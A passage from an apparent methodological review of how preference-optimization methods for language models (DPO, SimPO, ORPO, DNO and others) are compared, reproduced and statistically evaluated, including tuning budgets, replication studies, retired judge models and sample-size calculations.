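| IPO | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| ORPO | 28.3% | 25.7% |

ORPO falls from first to last because its lead comes from one setting that did much better than the next two. Either ORPO needs precise tuning or that run was lucky, and a second run at the same setting would help show which. Every pairwise mean is still at least 2.9 points above every pointwise mean.

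The search was also less equal than it looks. SimPO was run with only one learning rate at 8B because its developers had used the same data and a model of similar size. DPO and IPO did best with the highest learning rate in the grid, and on Mistral six of the eight methods did best with the lowest, so learning rates outside the grid might have worked even better.

### Comparing models at equal KL divergence

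A win rate at the best settings says nothing about how far training moved the model from its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between each trained model π and the fine-tuned model it started from:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For each β, they kept the model trained with the learning rate that gave the best LC win rate, and plotted its win rate against its KL divergence. A method's *Pareto front* consists of the points for which no other point has both a higher win rate and a smaller divergence.

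A plot like this can reveal when two methods differ mainly in how hard they push the model. Take two invented methods:

| KL divergence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 27% |

If a paper tested A at a divergence of 1.0 and B at 0.25, A would win by 5 points, even though B does at least as well as A at every divergence. With a smaller β, B would have matched A's 27%.

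In the plot for the 8B model, the pairwise methods reach higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlap. At 3B, the fronts aren't clearly separated. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that β has a different role in ORPO and ASFT, which score an answer by its odds (its probability divided by one minus that probability). A large β keeps a DPO model close to its starting point, but in ORPO and ASFT it only limits the size of the updates, so their divergence doesn't start near zero.

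Equal divergence is a useful test if developers want to preserve what the model could already do. It is a weaker guide to overall quality, because two models can change in different ways and still have the same divergence. Values from different papers are also hard to compare. The Llama plot runs from 0 to about 1.75, while Ahrabian and colleagues report 55 for their best DPO model. They sum the differences in log-probability over an answer, and their answers average about 120 tokens, so 55 is about 0.46 per token.

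### One setting for twenty variants

Li took the opposite approach and gave all methods nearly the same settings. The March 2026 study comprises about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, including runs of 20 DPO variants at 1.5B parameters, with five seeds each. Li built the preference pairs from the models' own solutions to GSM8K problems and measured accuracy on new GSM8K problems.

| Variant | Accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
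|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After a Bonferroni correction, a difference needed a p-value below 0.0026 to count as significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function changes scores by about 1 point, far less than using a larger model does. Li compares the result with a 2018 study in which most variants of an image-generation method did not beat the original.

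"No variant was significantly better" is a much weaker claim than "no variant is better". Suppose two methods each vary by 2 points between runs. With five runs each, a true gap of 4 points would pass the corrected significance threshold only about a quarter of the time, and the gap would have to be almost 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Li's appendix gives 1 point as the gap needed for an 80% chance, which can't be right. A real improvement could therefore easily produce a lead like ORPO's 4.1 points without reaching significance in this study.

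The result also depends on how much DPO's accuracy varied between runs. Its five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but in three later DPO runs at the same model size, accuracy ranged only from 48.2% to 49.6%. Comparing ORPO with those three runs would give a p-value of about 0.001, which is below the threshold. This comparison is only a rough check because it mixes two batches of runs.

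Li also found that a bug had given many runs the same data order regardless of seed, and reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training losses in all five runs. Accuracy still varied across those runs, even though identical models should get identical scores under greedy decoding. The source of that variation is unclear, so the p-values may not measure variation between training runs at all.

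SimPO's poor result is probably due in part to its settings. Li writes that the variants used their published defaults, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO, whose developers used a β of 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO scored almost the same in Li's main comparison (38.7%), which suggests that both experiments used the listed values.

SimPO weights each pair by σ(γ − βΔ), where γ is the margin and Δ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. The weight falls to one half when Δ = γ/β. With Li's values, Δ must reach 5, which means the better answer's tokens must be on average 148 times as likely as the worse answer's. With γ/β = 0.5, which Gorbatovski and colleagues took from the SimPO paper, 1.65 times as likely is enough. Li's SimPO therefore gave every pair almost equal weight, including those it had already learned.

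Li set β to 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO on GSM8K with Qwen 7B, the best β was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li's value was therefore good for DPO and very poor for SimPO. Even with a better setting, SimPO might not have come out ahead, since it scored 78.9% in the tuned experiments and DPO scored 83.0%.

Li's other main finding is that rankings reverse with model size:

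| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

The order at 7B is nearly the reverse of the order at 1.5B. Li used LoRA at 7B, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but there was little difference between LoRA and full training in a check at 3B. However, Li used the same learning rate at every size, and nobody knows whether it suited all sizes equally. SimPO's first place also depends on strict reading of the answers. So although the reversal is good evidence that rankings at fixed settings can change with size, it is weak evidence about how the methods would rank if each had its best settings.

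Accuracy in mathematics also measures something different from a win rate, because a method can help a model finish a calculation in the required format without improving its advice or essays. The results did not carry over even within mathematics, where the scores of five methods at 1.5B parameters spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

### Equal search budgets

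A compromise is to give every method the same number of tries. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* for seventeen methods, with more than 3,500 training runs on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each method, they tried up to three values for each of three settings: the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, and one setting specific to the method. They discussed the choices with the methods' developers.

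The winners were DPO, IPO, a method that imitates the best of several answers, and two reinforcement-learning methods. The ranking depended on the task. IPO beat the SFT model on 69% of summaries but only 51% of dialogues, while DPO beat it on 69% of both. The version of DPO tested generates new pairs during training, so its result doesn't directly apply to the usual version. These win rates come from 200 prompts, so a gap between two methods must be roughly 7 to 9 points to be significant. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 4.

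Giving each method the same number of tries did not guarantee that all were tuned equally well. In about two thirds of the listed cases, the best learning rate was the lowest in the grid, so any method that needed an even lower one could not reach its best result. The highest rate was never the best, yet it took up a third of every method's tries.

Equal tuning also has no clear definition. SimPO has a margin to tune as well as β, so with the same number of runs for each method, researchers can test fewer values of each setting for SimPO than of β for DPO. If they instead test the same number of values for each setting, SimPO gets more runs and a better chance that one scores well by luck. Ahrabian and colleagues searched 24 combinations of β and margin for SimPO but only five values of β for DPO, with the same choice of learning rates and training lengths for both.

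These studies also differ greatly in cost.

| Study | Methods | Search for each method | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 3 | 5 to 24 combinations, times learning rates and training lengths | about 86,000 GPU-hours |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8 | 7 to 36 settings at 8B | about 15,600 GPU-hours |
| Spangher and colleagues | 17 | up to 27 settings per task | more than 30,000 TPU-hours |
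| Li | 20 variants of DPO | none | about 235 GPU-hours (whole study) |

### Whether robustness to poor tuning is a merit

One argument for default settings is that most developers can't run a long search, so a method that works well without one is better in practice. Ahrabian and colleagues, who make this argument, trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that adjusts for length. They scored the answers with a reward model. At their best settings, the three methods had similar average scores. The researchers then took each method's 75th-percentile setting, which is better than three quarters of the settings they tried. DPO's win rate against SimPO was 47.5% with both at their best settings and 44.3% with both at the 75th percentile. Many DPO runs had learned almost nothing beyond the SFT model.

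The argument is reasonable, but a percentile depends on the grid as well as the method, because adding bad values to the search can lower a method's 75th percentile. For DPO, Ahrabian and colleagues tried β from 0.01 to 0.5. Much of that range may have been too high, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β on UltraFeedback was between 0.003 and 0.01. They also found that methods with a reference model, such as DPO, were generally less likely to get worse at poor settings. The evidence on which method is more robust is therefore mixed.

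The number of runs a developer can afford changes the answer as well. Suppose 10% of method A's settings give a win rate of 30% and the rest give 20%, while method B always gets 25%. If a developer tries *k* settings at random and can tell which is best, A's expected win rate is 20 + 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ):

| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
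| 20 | 28.8% | 25.0% |

B is better for developers who can do up to six runs, and A is better for everyone else. A paper could honestly report either method as the winner if it stated the budget. Comparing a tuned A with an untuned B, or the reverse, would not help either group choose between them.

Robustness is a merit, so researchers have to measure it for both methods. They can't measure it from a single run of a competitor at its default settings, especially if those defaults come from another model or dataset. A better test would choose each method's settings on one starting model and apply them unchanged to another.

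Using the same fixed settings for two methods is most defensible when the methods differ by one small change and the settings mean the same thing in both, as in the direct comparison of plain HyPO and DPO. A claim about what a method can do at all should be judged by the method's best achievable result, which requires search grids wide enough that the best values don't lie at the edge. The usual claim is that developers should switch to a new method. Giving each method an equal search budget comes closest to the choice those developers face, as long as the researchers select the settings on prompts that aren't used for the reported results.

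Such a search would take a lot of compute for a large table. Yuan and colleagues' table covers nine methods on four starting models, so trying 24 settings for each combination would take 864 training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours on eight GPUs per run, and at that rate the search would take between 864 and 1,728 GPU-days. Tuning only the new method, DPO and the strongest other competitor would take a third of that.

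## What happens when published results are repeated

Very few teams can do 864 training runs to check a published table. But researchers working on preference optimization often repeat earlier results because they need to compare their own methods with older ones. When a new number differs from the old one, the possible causes depend on how much of the original work the second team redid.

### Four ways to repeat a result

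To measure a win rate, researchers run training code to produce a model, generate answers with it, and have a judge evaluate those answers. A second team can repeat the process from the training code, or start from the original model, its answers or the judge's verdicts.

- *Rescoring saved answers* means having a judge compare the same texts again. With the original judge, a change can come only from the judge's own randomness or from the software that reads the verdicts. With another judge, it shows how far the result depended on the first one.
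- *Regenerating answers from released weights* also tests the decoding settings, the chat template and the luck of sampling.
- *Retraining with released code* adds the variation between training runs. It can expose settings that the code leaves open, such as library versions, but it repeats any bug in the code.
- *Re-implementing from the paper* can expose such a bug, or a gain that came from a detail nobody wrote down. It is also the hardest to interpret when it fails, since the second team may have made the mistake.

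The usual standard error of 1.4 to 1.7 points is a poor guide to how much these repeats should differ, because much of it comes from the choice of prompts, and both teams use the same 805. When Song and colleagues varied only the answers, the LC win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The difference between two such evaluations would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a difference above 2.5 would be unusual. If training runs also vary by 1.5 points, the value assumed earlier for illustration, two complete repeats could differ by 4 or 5 points.

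### SimPO and DPO in two papers

*AlphaPO*, first released in January 2025, proposes a method that changes the shape of SimPO's score for each answer. Its tables include DPO and SimPO for comparison, so they also repeat part of the table in *SimPO*. Because the paper proposes neither of these two methods, its developers had little obvious reason to favor one over the other.

The paper doesn't explicitly say that its developers retrained models with both methods, but the details suggest they did. They generated new training answers from the starting models and list training settings for DPO and SimPO. The only downloaded models they list are the starting models.

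The two set-ups are close. Both teams sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and had a small ranking model called PairRM pick the best and the worst. The second team took its DPO settings from the first, used almost the same settings for SimPO, and kept the same decoding temperatures, opponents and judge. It generated new training answers, ran the training again, and used a different type of GPU. The leads below are calculated from unrounded figures.

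| Starting model and measure | Original: DPO | Original: SimPO | SimPO's lead | Repeat: DPO | Repeat: SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama instruct, LC | 40.3% | 44.7% | 4.4 | 39.2% | 42.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama instruct, raw | 37.9% | 40.5% | 2.6 | 36.8% | 36.9% | 0.1 |
| Llama instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 33.8% | 1.2 | 34.1% | 32.8% | −1.3 |
| Mistral instruct, LC | 26.8% | 32.1% | 5.3 | 22.0% | 29.7% | 7.8 |
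| Mistral instruct, raw | 24.9% | 34.8% | 9.9 | 22.2% | 31.1% | 9.0 |
| Mistral instruct, Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 | 14.8% | 21.5% | 6.7 |

On Llama, SimPO's LC lead shrank by 1.5 points. That change is calculated from the scores of four models, two in each paper, so random variation in their answers alone would give it a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If each model's score also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs, the total rises to 3.5. The two papers therefore agree on the LC lead as closely as we could expect.

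The reversal on Arena-Hard could easily be noise. In the second paper, the 95% intervals are 31.5% to 35.9% for DPO and 30.5% to 34.9% for SimPO, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Both papers found a gap smaller than that, with a different method ahead in each. Together, the results suggest that the methods are about equally good on this benchmark with this starting model.

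The raw and LC results on Llama came apart in the repeat because the answers differed in length. In the original, SimPO's and DPO's answers were almost equally long (1,825 and 1,837 characters). In the repeat, SimPO's were shorter, at 1,759 characters against 1,885, and the length correction turned a tie into a lead of 2.9 points. The same pattern appears in two further comparisons in the second paper:

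| Starting model and ranking model | LC lead of SimPO | Raw lead | Arena-Hard lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama instruct, ArmoRM | 4.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct, ArmoRM | 5.9 | 1.6 | −1.7 |

So SimPO's LC lead over DPO has held up in all of these comparisons, but its lead on the other two measures has held up only on Mistral.

Switching the model that ranked the training answers from PairRM to the stronger ArmoRM had a larger effect than switching methods. On Llama, this switch raised the LC win rate by 8.0 points for DPO and 9.6 for SimPO, although some training settings changed at the same time.

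The scores themselves are harder to explain than the gaps between methods. All eight AlpacaEval figures in the first table are lower in the repeat, and DPO on Mistral fell by 4.8 LC points. Song and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.0 point between sets of answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, so sampling variation can hardly explain that drop. An unlucky training run or a difference in software might. Combining rows from the two papers could make the comparison badly wrong. For example, SimPO's original 32.1% on Mistral is 10 points above DPO's repeated 22.0%, about twice the lead in the original paper.

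The second team trained only instruct models, so it also didn't test the two "up to" figures in SimPO's abstract, which both come from base models. The nearest test is the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, where SimPO led DPO by 0.9 LC points and by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard. In the original, the leads on base Llama were 3.8 and 7.5. The smaller leads suggest that better tuning of DPO would shrink the original ones, but they don't refute the original figures, because the starting models and the searches for settings differ.

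### What can go wrong with released code and weights

SimPO's developers released their code, the models they trained with each method, and advice for repeating the results. They call the learning rate the most important setting and recommend trying 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They warn that at 10⁻⁵ a model may write incoherent text or repeat itself endlessly. That is only ten times the highest rate they recommend, so a team that guessed the rate could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

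The original experiments used β values of 2.0 to 2.5, but the developers now pass on a suggestion from researchers at Meta that about 10 may work better. The comparisons with ArmoRM above used 10. Someone who follows the current advice is therefore testing a slightly different, and probably better, method than the one in the original table.

A further problem affects people who only download the weights. Software puts a start-of-text marker in front of each prompt before a Llama 3 model reads it. After an update to the Llama 3 tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, SimPO's developers found that prompts sometimes began with two markers when they generated answers with vLLM, a popular program for running models. The model then gets an input unlike those it saw in training, but nothing crashes and the answers may still look normal. The developers say the second marker can affect evaluation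 results, but they don't say by how much. They recommend using the older tokenizer and checking that each prompt has only one marker.

This bug might have lowered the Llama figures in the repeat, but it can't explain the drop on Mistral, which uses a different tokenizer. A saved copy of the exact input tokens would expose the bug, but rescoring saved answers would not, because the error is in the model's input.

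### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues went further and rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) from its description. Rosset and colleagues introduced DNO in 2024, and Tsai and colleagues know of no earlier independent re-implementation.

DNO starts from a different idea of the best model. DPO assumes that every answer has a score, which rules out circular preferences. DNO looks for a model π* that no other model beats more than half the time:

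$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\quad\text{for every competing model }\pi$$

Such a model is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy in a two-player game that leaves the opponent no winning reply. In theory, DNO approaches it by repeatedly training a model to prefer answers that would often beat the model's own current answers. Estimating those win rates for every answer would cost too much, so the practical version uses scores from a stronger model, called the teacher. One round in the main experiments of Tsai and colleagues works as follows:

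1. The model writes five answers to each prompt in a third of UltraFeedback, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. GPT-4o, the teacher, has also answered each prompt. It scores all six answers from 0 to 6.
3. The software forms pairs in which the better answer scores at least 5 and the worse one at least 2 points less. A gap of 1 point is enough when the model's own answer beats the teacher's.
4. Some pairs from earlier rounds come back into the training set, up to 30% of those from the round before.
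5. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and β = 0.1. The reference model is the model as it stood at the start of the round.

After three rounds, the LC win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as judge, were as follows.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
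| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

These results broadly support the original paper. Rosset and colleagues, who also started from a Mistral model, reported a raw win rate of 25.0% for DNO after three rounds and 18.2% for DPO, a gap of 6.8 points. DNO's lead was larger in both new experiments, at 10.7 points on Llama and 12.7 on Mistral. The re-implementation also reproduced the order of three rules for choosing pairs. Always preferring the teacher's answer gave an LC win rate of 35.2%, accepting only pairs where the teacher's answer scored higher gave 38.0%, and the full rule gave 43.9%. In raw win rate, however, the first rule did as well as the full one.

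The new study can't show that the original numbers were right, because almost everything around the method changed, including the starting models, teacher, opponents and judge. Even the ranking of DNO and DPO depended on the opponent in the first two rounds. Both studies also used one model as the teacher, an opponent and the judge: GPT-4o in the new study and GPT-4 Turbo in the original. In each round of the new study, GPT-4o's own answer was the better one in 23% to 67% of the training pairs. If a judge favors models trained on its own answers, as the work on preference leakage suggests, both studies would find the same inflated gain.

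The experiments also don't show which part of DNO produces its lead over DPO. The DPO model learned from UltraFeedback's stored answers, which older models wrote, while the DNO model learned partly from GPT-4o's. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers, DNO's LC win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as DPO's. They identify the missing control, training DPO once on the pairs from DNO's first round. Without that control, a better teacher model could still explain most of the gain. The experiments don't test whether DNO handles circular preferences, which was its original motivation.

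Each configuration ran once, with the same seed, but the paper happens to include three full Llama runs that used versions of the same procedure. The two compared earlier reached 45.3% and 43.9%. The third, part of a test of different score gaps, used the same gap of 2 points but separate scripts, and reached only 37.7%. It was also limited to 2,000 training steps per round, but that probably explains little of the difference, because 2,000 steps at 32 pairs each can cover 64,000 pairs and the run selected only 55,402. One team's results for versions of the same procedure therefore differed by up to 7.6 points, close to the 8.3 points by which DNO beat DPO.

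The learning rate had an effect of similar size, moving results by 5 to 10 points. For each experiment, Tsai and colleagues tried two rates that differed by a factor of ten and kept whichever did better after the first epoch or round. They do not state whether they made this choice using the same benchmark as the final results. If they did, the reported figures would be somewhat too high.

The experiments date from 2024 and the paper from November 2026. The team also had no record of which model wrote the reference answers for the runs in which an open-weight model replaced GPT-4o as the rater. If GPT-4o wrote them, those runs still depended on a proprietary model for part of their training data. Tsai and colleagues therefore claim only that an open-weight model can do the rating.

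Tsai and colleagues also tested SPPO (a self-play method) and an online version of DPO. Both ended slightly below the Llama starting model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because they tried only two learning rates. That caution seems right, since the AlphaPO paper reports that applying SPPO to a Llama model already trained with SimPO raised the LC win rate from 42.1% to 45.1%.

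### Different seeds, identical runs

Training a model several times shows how much chance affects the result only if the runs differ. In Li's study of post-training methods, DPO scored exactly 51.18% on the GSM8K math test with each of three seeds.

The cause was a default setting in PyTorch. When training uses several GPUs, the library's DistributedSampler component sets the order of the data using its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer passes another. Li's software didn't pass one, so the seed that Li changed had no effect on the order. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights and nothing else varied, so the supposedly separate runs made identical updates.

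Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Before the fix | After the fix, three seeds | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.0% | 54.4% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5%, 52.2%, 52.0% | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3%, 53.2%, 48.9% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% | 38.7% |

Li stresses that the order of the averages stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. IPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points, and SimPO fell a further 4.8 points. KTO's three runs span more than 4 points, so a single run could have put it above IPO or below DPO. Before the fix, the standard deviation across runs was zero, so even the smallest difference between two methods would have looked certain.

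The corrected standard deviations are still a little too small. Li divides by the number of runs, whereas the usual sample estimate divides by one less than that. This understates the spread by 18% for three runs and 29% for two. DPO's figure at three billion parameters, based on two runs, should be 2.8 points instead of 2.0.

The fix may also have missed some runs. At three billion parameters, DPO with seed 42 scored 16.45% both before and after the fix, and SimPO scored 6.90% both times. Two exact matches would be unlikely if the order of the data had changed.

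Li suspects that the same bug affects other studies. It is easy to miss in a paper that reports only averages, but easy to find in the raw results, because separate runs rarely get exactly the same score. Using one data order for every method can make a comparison fairer, but counting five copies of one run as five runs is a mistake.

### When the judge no longer exists

Most of the experiments in this field depend on models that only OpenAI can run, and OpenAI is shutting them down.

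| Model | Use in the evaluations discussed here | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | Opponent on Arena-Hard | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | Default judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2, default judge on Arena-Hard | March 26 or October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Second opponent of Tsai and colleagues | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Teacher, judge and opponent of Tsai and colleagues | October 23, 2026 (first version); January 14, 2027 (later versions) |
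| GPT-4.1 mini | Judge of Haldar and colleagues | January 14, 2027 |

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives both dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, listing it among the models shut down in March and again among those due to shut down in October. After OpenAI gave notice in April of the October shutdowns, a user replied on its developer forum that the model was already gone (*Deprecation notice*, 2026). Both dates have passed by December 2026, so the difference no longer matters. OpenAI announced in October that the later versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and their mini versions, will shut down in January.

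Both benchmarks had made a preview model their default judge. OpenAI now warns that it may retire such models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also says that some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity. Few academic groups are likely to do so.

Benchmarks use stored answers from the opponent model, so if that model becomes unavailable, researchers can still compare new models against it for as long as the files exist. However, they can't extend the comparison to new prompts.

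Losing the judge is worse, because every new answer has to be judged. Nobody can now use OpenAI's standard service to check whether the original judge would give SimPO's saved answers the same win rate again. The weights of the SimPO and DPO models are still available, but a new evaluation must use a different judge, which could account for any difference from the published figures. The causes of the lower win rates in the AlphaPO paper may therefore stay unknown.

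From January 14, 2027, a team repeating a DNO run that used GPT-4o as the teacher will have to change the teacher as well as the judge. Such a run takes about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half for reference answers and half for ratings, plus 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs.

### Open-weight judges and saved verdicts

One remedy is to use a judge model whose weights anyone can download, so that no company can withdraw it. To repeat the result, a second team also needs the judge's instructions, its chat template and the version of the software that runs it, since a stray start-of-text marker could affect the judge's output as easily as that of the models being compared. Even then, small numerical differences between GPUs can occasionally change a close verdict.

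A permanent judge may still be a poor one. In Fiedler's example, two AI judges ranked two models in opposite orders, and one of those judges came from the open Gemma family. Tsai and colleagues tested open-weight models only as raters of training data. They noticed that Mistral Large followed the required format less consistently than GPT-4o, but they also cite work in which open models trained specifically as evaluators matched or beat GPT-4 on tests of reward models. Developers can train against an open judge as often as they like, which makes its weaknesses easier to exploit. A judge that never changes will also eventually be weaker than the models it compares.

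If a team publishes, for every prompt, both answers, the order in which the judge saw them, and the judge's full reply, others can check the results without rerunning the judge. They can recompute the win rate, count ties differently, refit the length correction, look for unreadable replies and run a paired comparison. The 108 AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates of Yuan and colleagues rest on 46,980 comparisons, which would fit in a fairly small file. The AlphaPO paper includes a little of this information. It shows the share of prompts on which AlphaPO beat the opponent and SimPO did not, and the reverse, which is most of what a paired comparison of those two methods needs. It has no such chart for SimPO and DPO, so readers can't analyze that disputed gap in the same way.

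Researchers can use old verdicts to help replace a judge, though not to evaluate a new model. If the new judge rescores the same saved answers, they can compare its verdicts with the old ones prompt by prompt and see whether the gaps between methods remain. Researchers can still collect verdicts from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for this purpose before January 14, 2027. For GPT-4 Turbo, they can use only verdicts that have already been saved.

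## Proposed statistical and reporting standards

If a team publishes its judge's verdicts, other people can recompute its win rates, but they still can't tell how many settings the team tried for each method or whether the experiment was large enough to detect the reported gap. Statisticians, conferences and government institutes have proposed standards for reporting such information, though each standard covers only some of the possible problems.

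### Error bars and paired differences

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as an experiment whose questions are a random sample from a much larger set, and makes five recommendations:

- Report the standard error of every score, along with the number of questions.
- When questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one text, use *clustered* standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group.
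- Reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question, or by scoring the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
- Compare two models question by question, and report the gap, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores.
- Calculate in advance whether the benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

The advice on comparing two models would help preference-optimization papers most. If a paper reports each model's standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions, readers can calculate the standard error of the paired difference.

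Standard errors can be much larger when they account for groups of related questions. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary 0.44. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five older datasets, and a training method might suit some of them better than others. But five groups are too few to estimate that variation with clustered errors. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about planning the number of sources as well as the number of problems.

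Whether the error from the choice of prompts matters depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed benchmark from its expected score on similar questions. Someone who only wants to know which method does better on AlpacaEval's own prompts can ignore this source of error, so the relevant error is smaller.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one sampled answer per question, the total variance is 1/4, of which only 1/12 comes from differences between questions. Averaging several answers per question can remove most of the remaining variance. With greedy decoding, every chance becomes 0 or 1. The total variance is still 1/4, but it now comes entirely from differences between questions, so sampling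 more answers per question can't reduce it.

### How many prompts it takes to detect a 2-point gap

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed in a paired comparison:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two models. The σ² terms are the random variation in each model's answers, and *K* is the number of answers per question. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

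In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation uses ω² = 1/9, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. However, Miller also assumes that the answers add no randomness. With one sampled answer per question, scored as right or wrong, and the other assumptions unchanged, the comparison would require about 3,600 questions.

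For a 2-point gap between two methods with win rates near 40%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Type of judgment | Different prompts for each method | Same prompts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 9,400 per method | 4,700 |
| Graded | 6,200 per method | 3,100 |

The figures for graded judgments assume a standard error of 1.4 points on 805 prompts, as in the earlier example. If the correlation is only 0.38, the number of prompts needed for a paired comparison with yes-or-no judgments rises to about 5,800. So even a paired comparison needs roughly four to seven times as many prompts as AlpacaEval 2 has.

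Sampling more answers per prompt can partly make up for a fixed set of prompts. Suppose each model's judgments have a variance of 0.09 from differences between prompts and 0.15 from random variation in the answers, and the two models' chances of winning have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. With 805 prompts and 80% power, an evaluation can then detect a gap of 5.7 points using one answer per prompt, or 2.5 points using ten.

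More prompts and answers don't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs vary with a standard deviation of σ_run and each method has *R* runs, the error of the gap is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{gap})=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{V}{n}}$$

where *V* is the variance of the paired difference on one prompt. The table shows the smallest gap that an experiment could detect with 80% power, for yes-or-no judgments, a correlation of 0.5 and the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points assumed earlier.

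| Training runs per method | 805 prompts | 4,700 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 points | 6.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 5.9 points | 4.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |

With one run per method, even a benchmark with unlimited prompts could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 5.9 points. Ten runs per method on 805 prompts still cannot reliably detect a 2-point gap, so a claim about a gap that small needs both many runs and a larger benchmark. The detectable gaps given for few runs are somewhat too low, because they assume the variation between runs is known, and researchers with three runs have only a rough estimate of it.

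### When there are only 100 prompts

Miller's confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works for small benchmarks. They simulated results for models with known success rates and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If a model gets every question right, the interval based on the central limit theorem has zero width.

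For yes-or-no results, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

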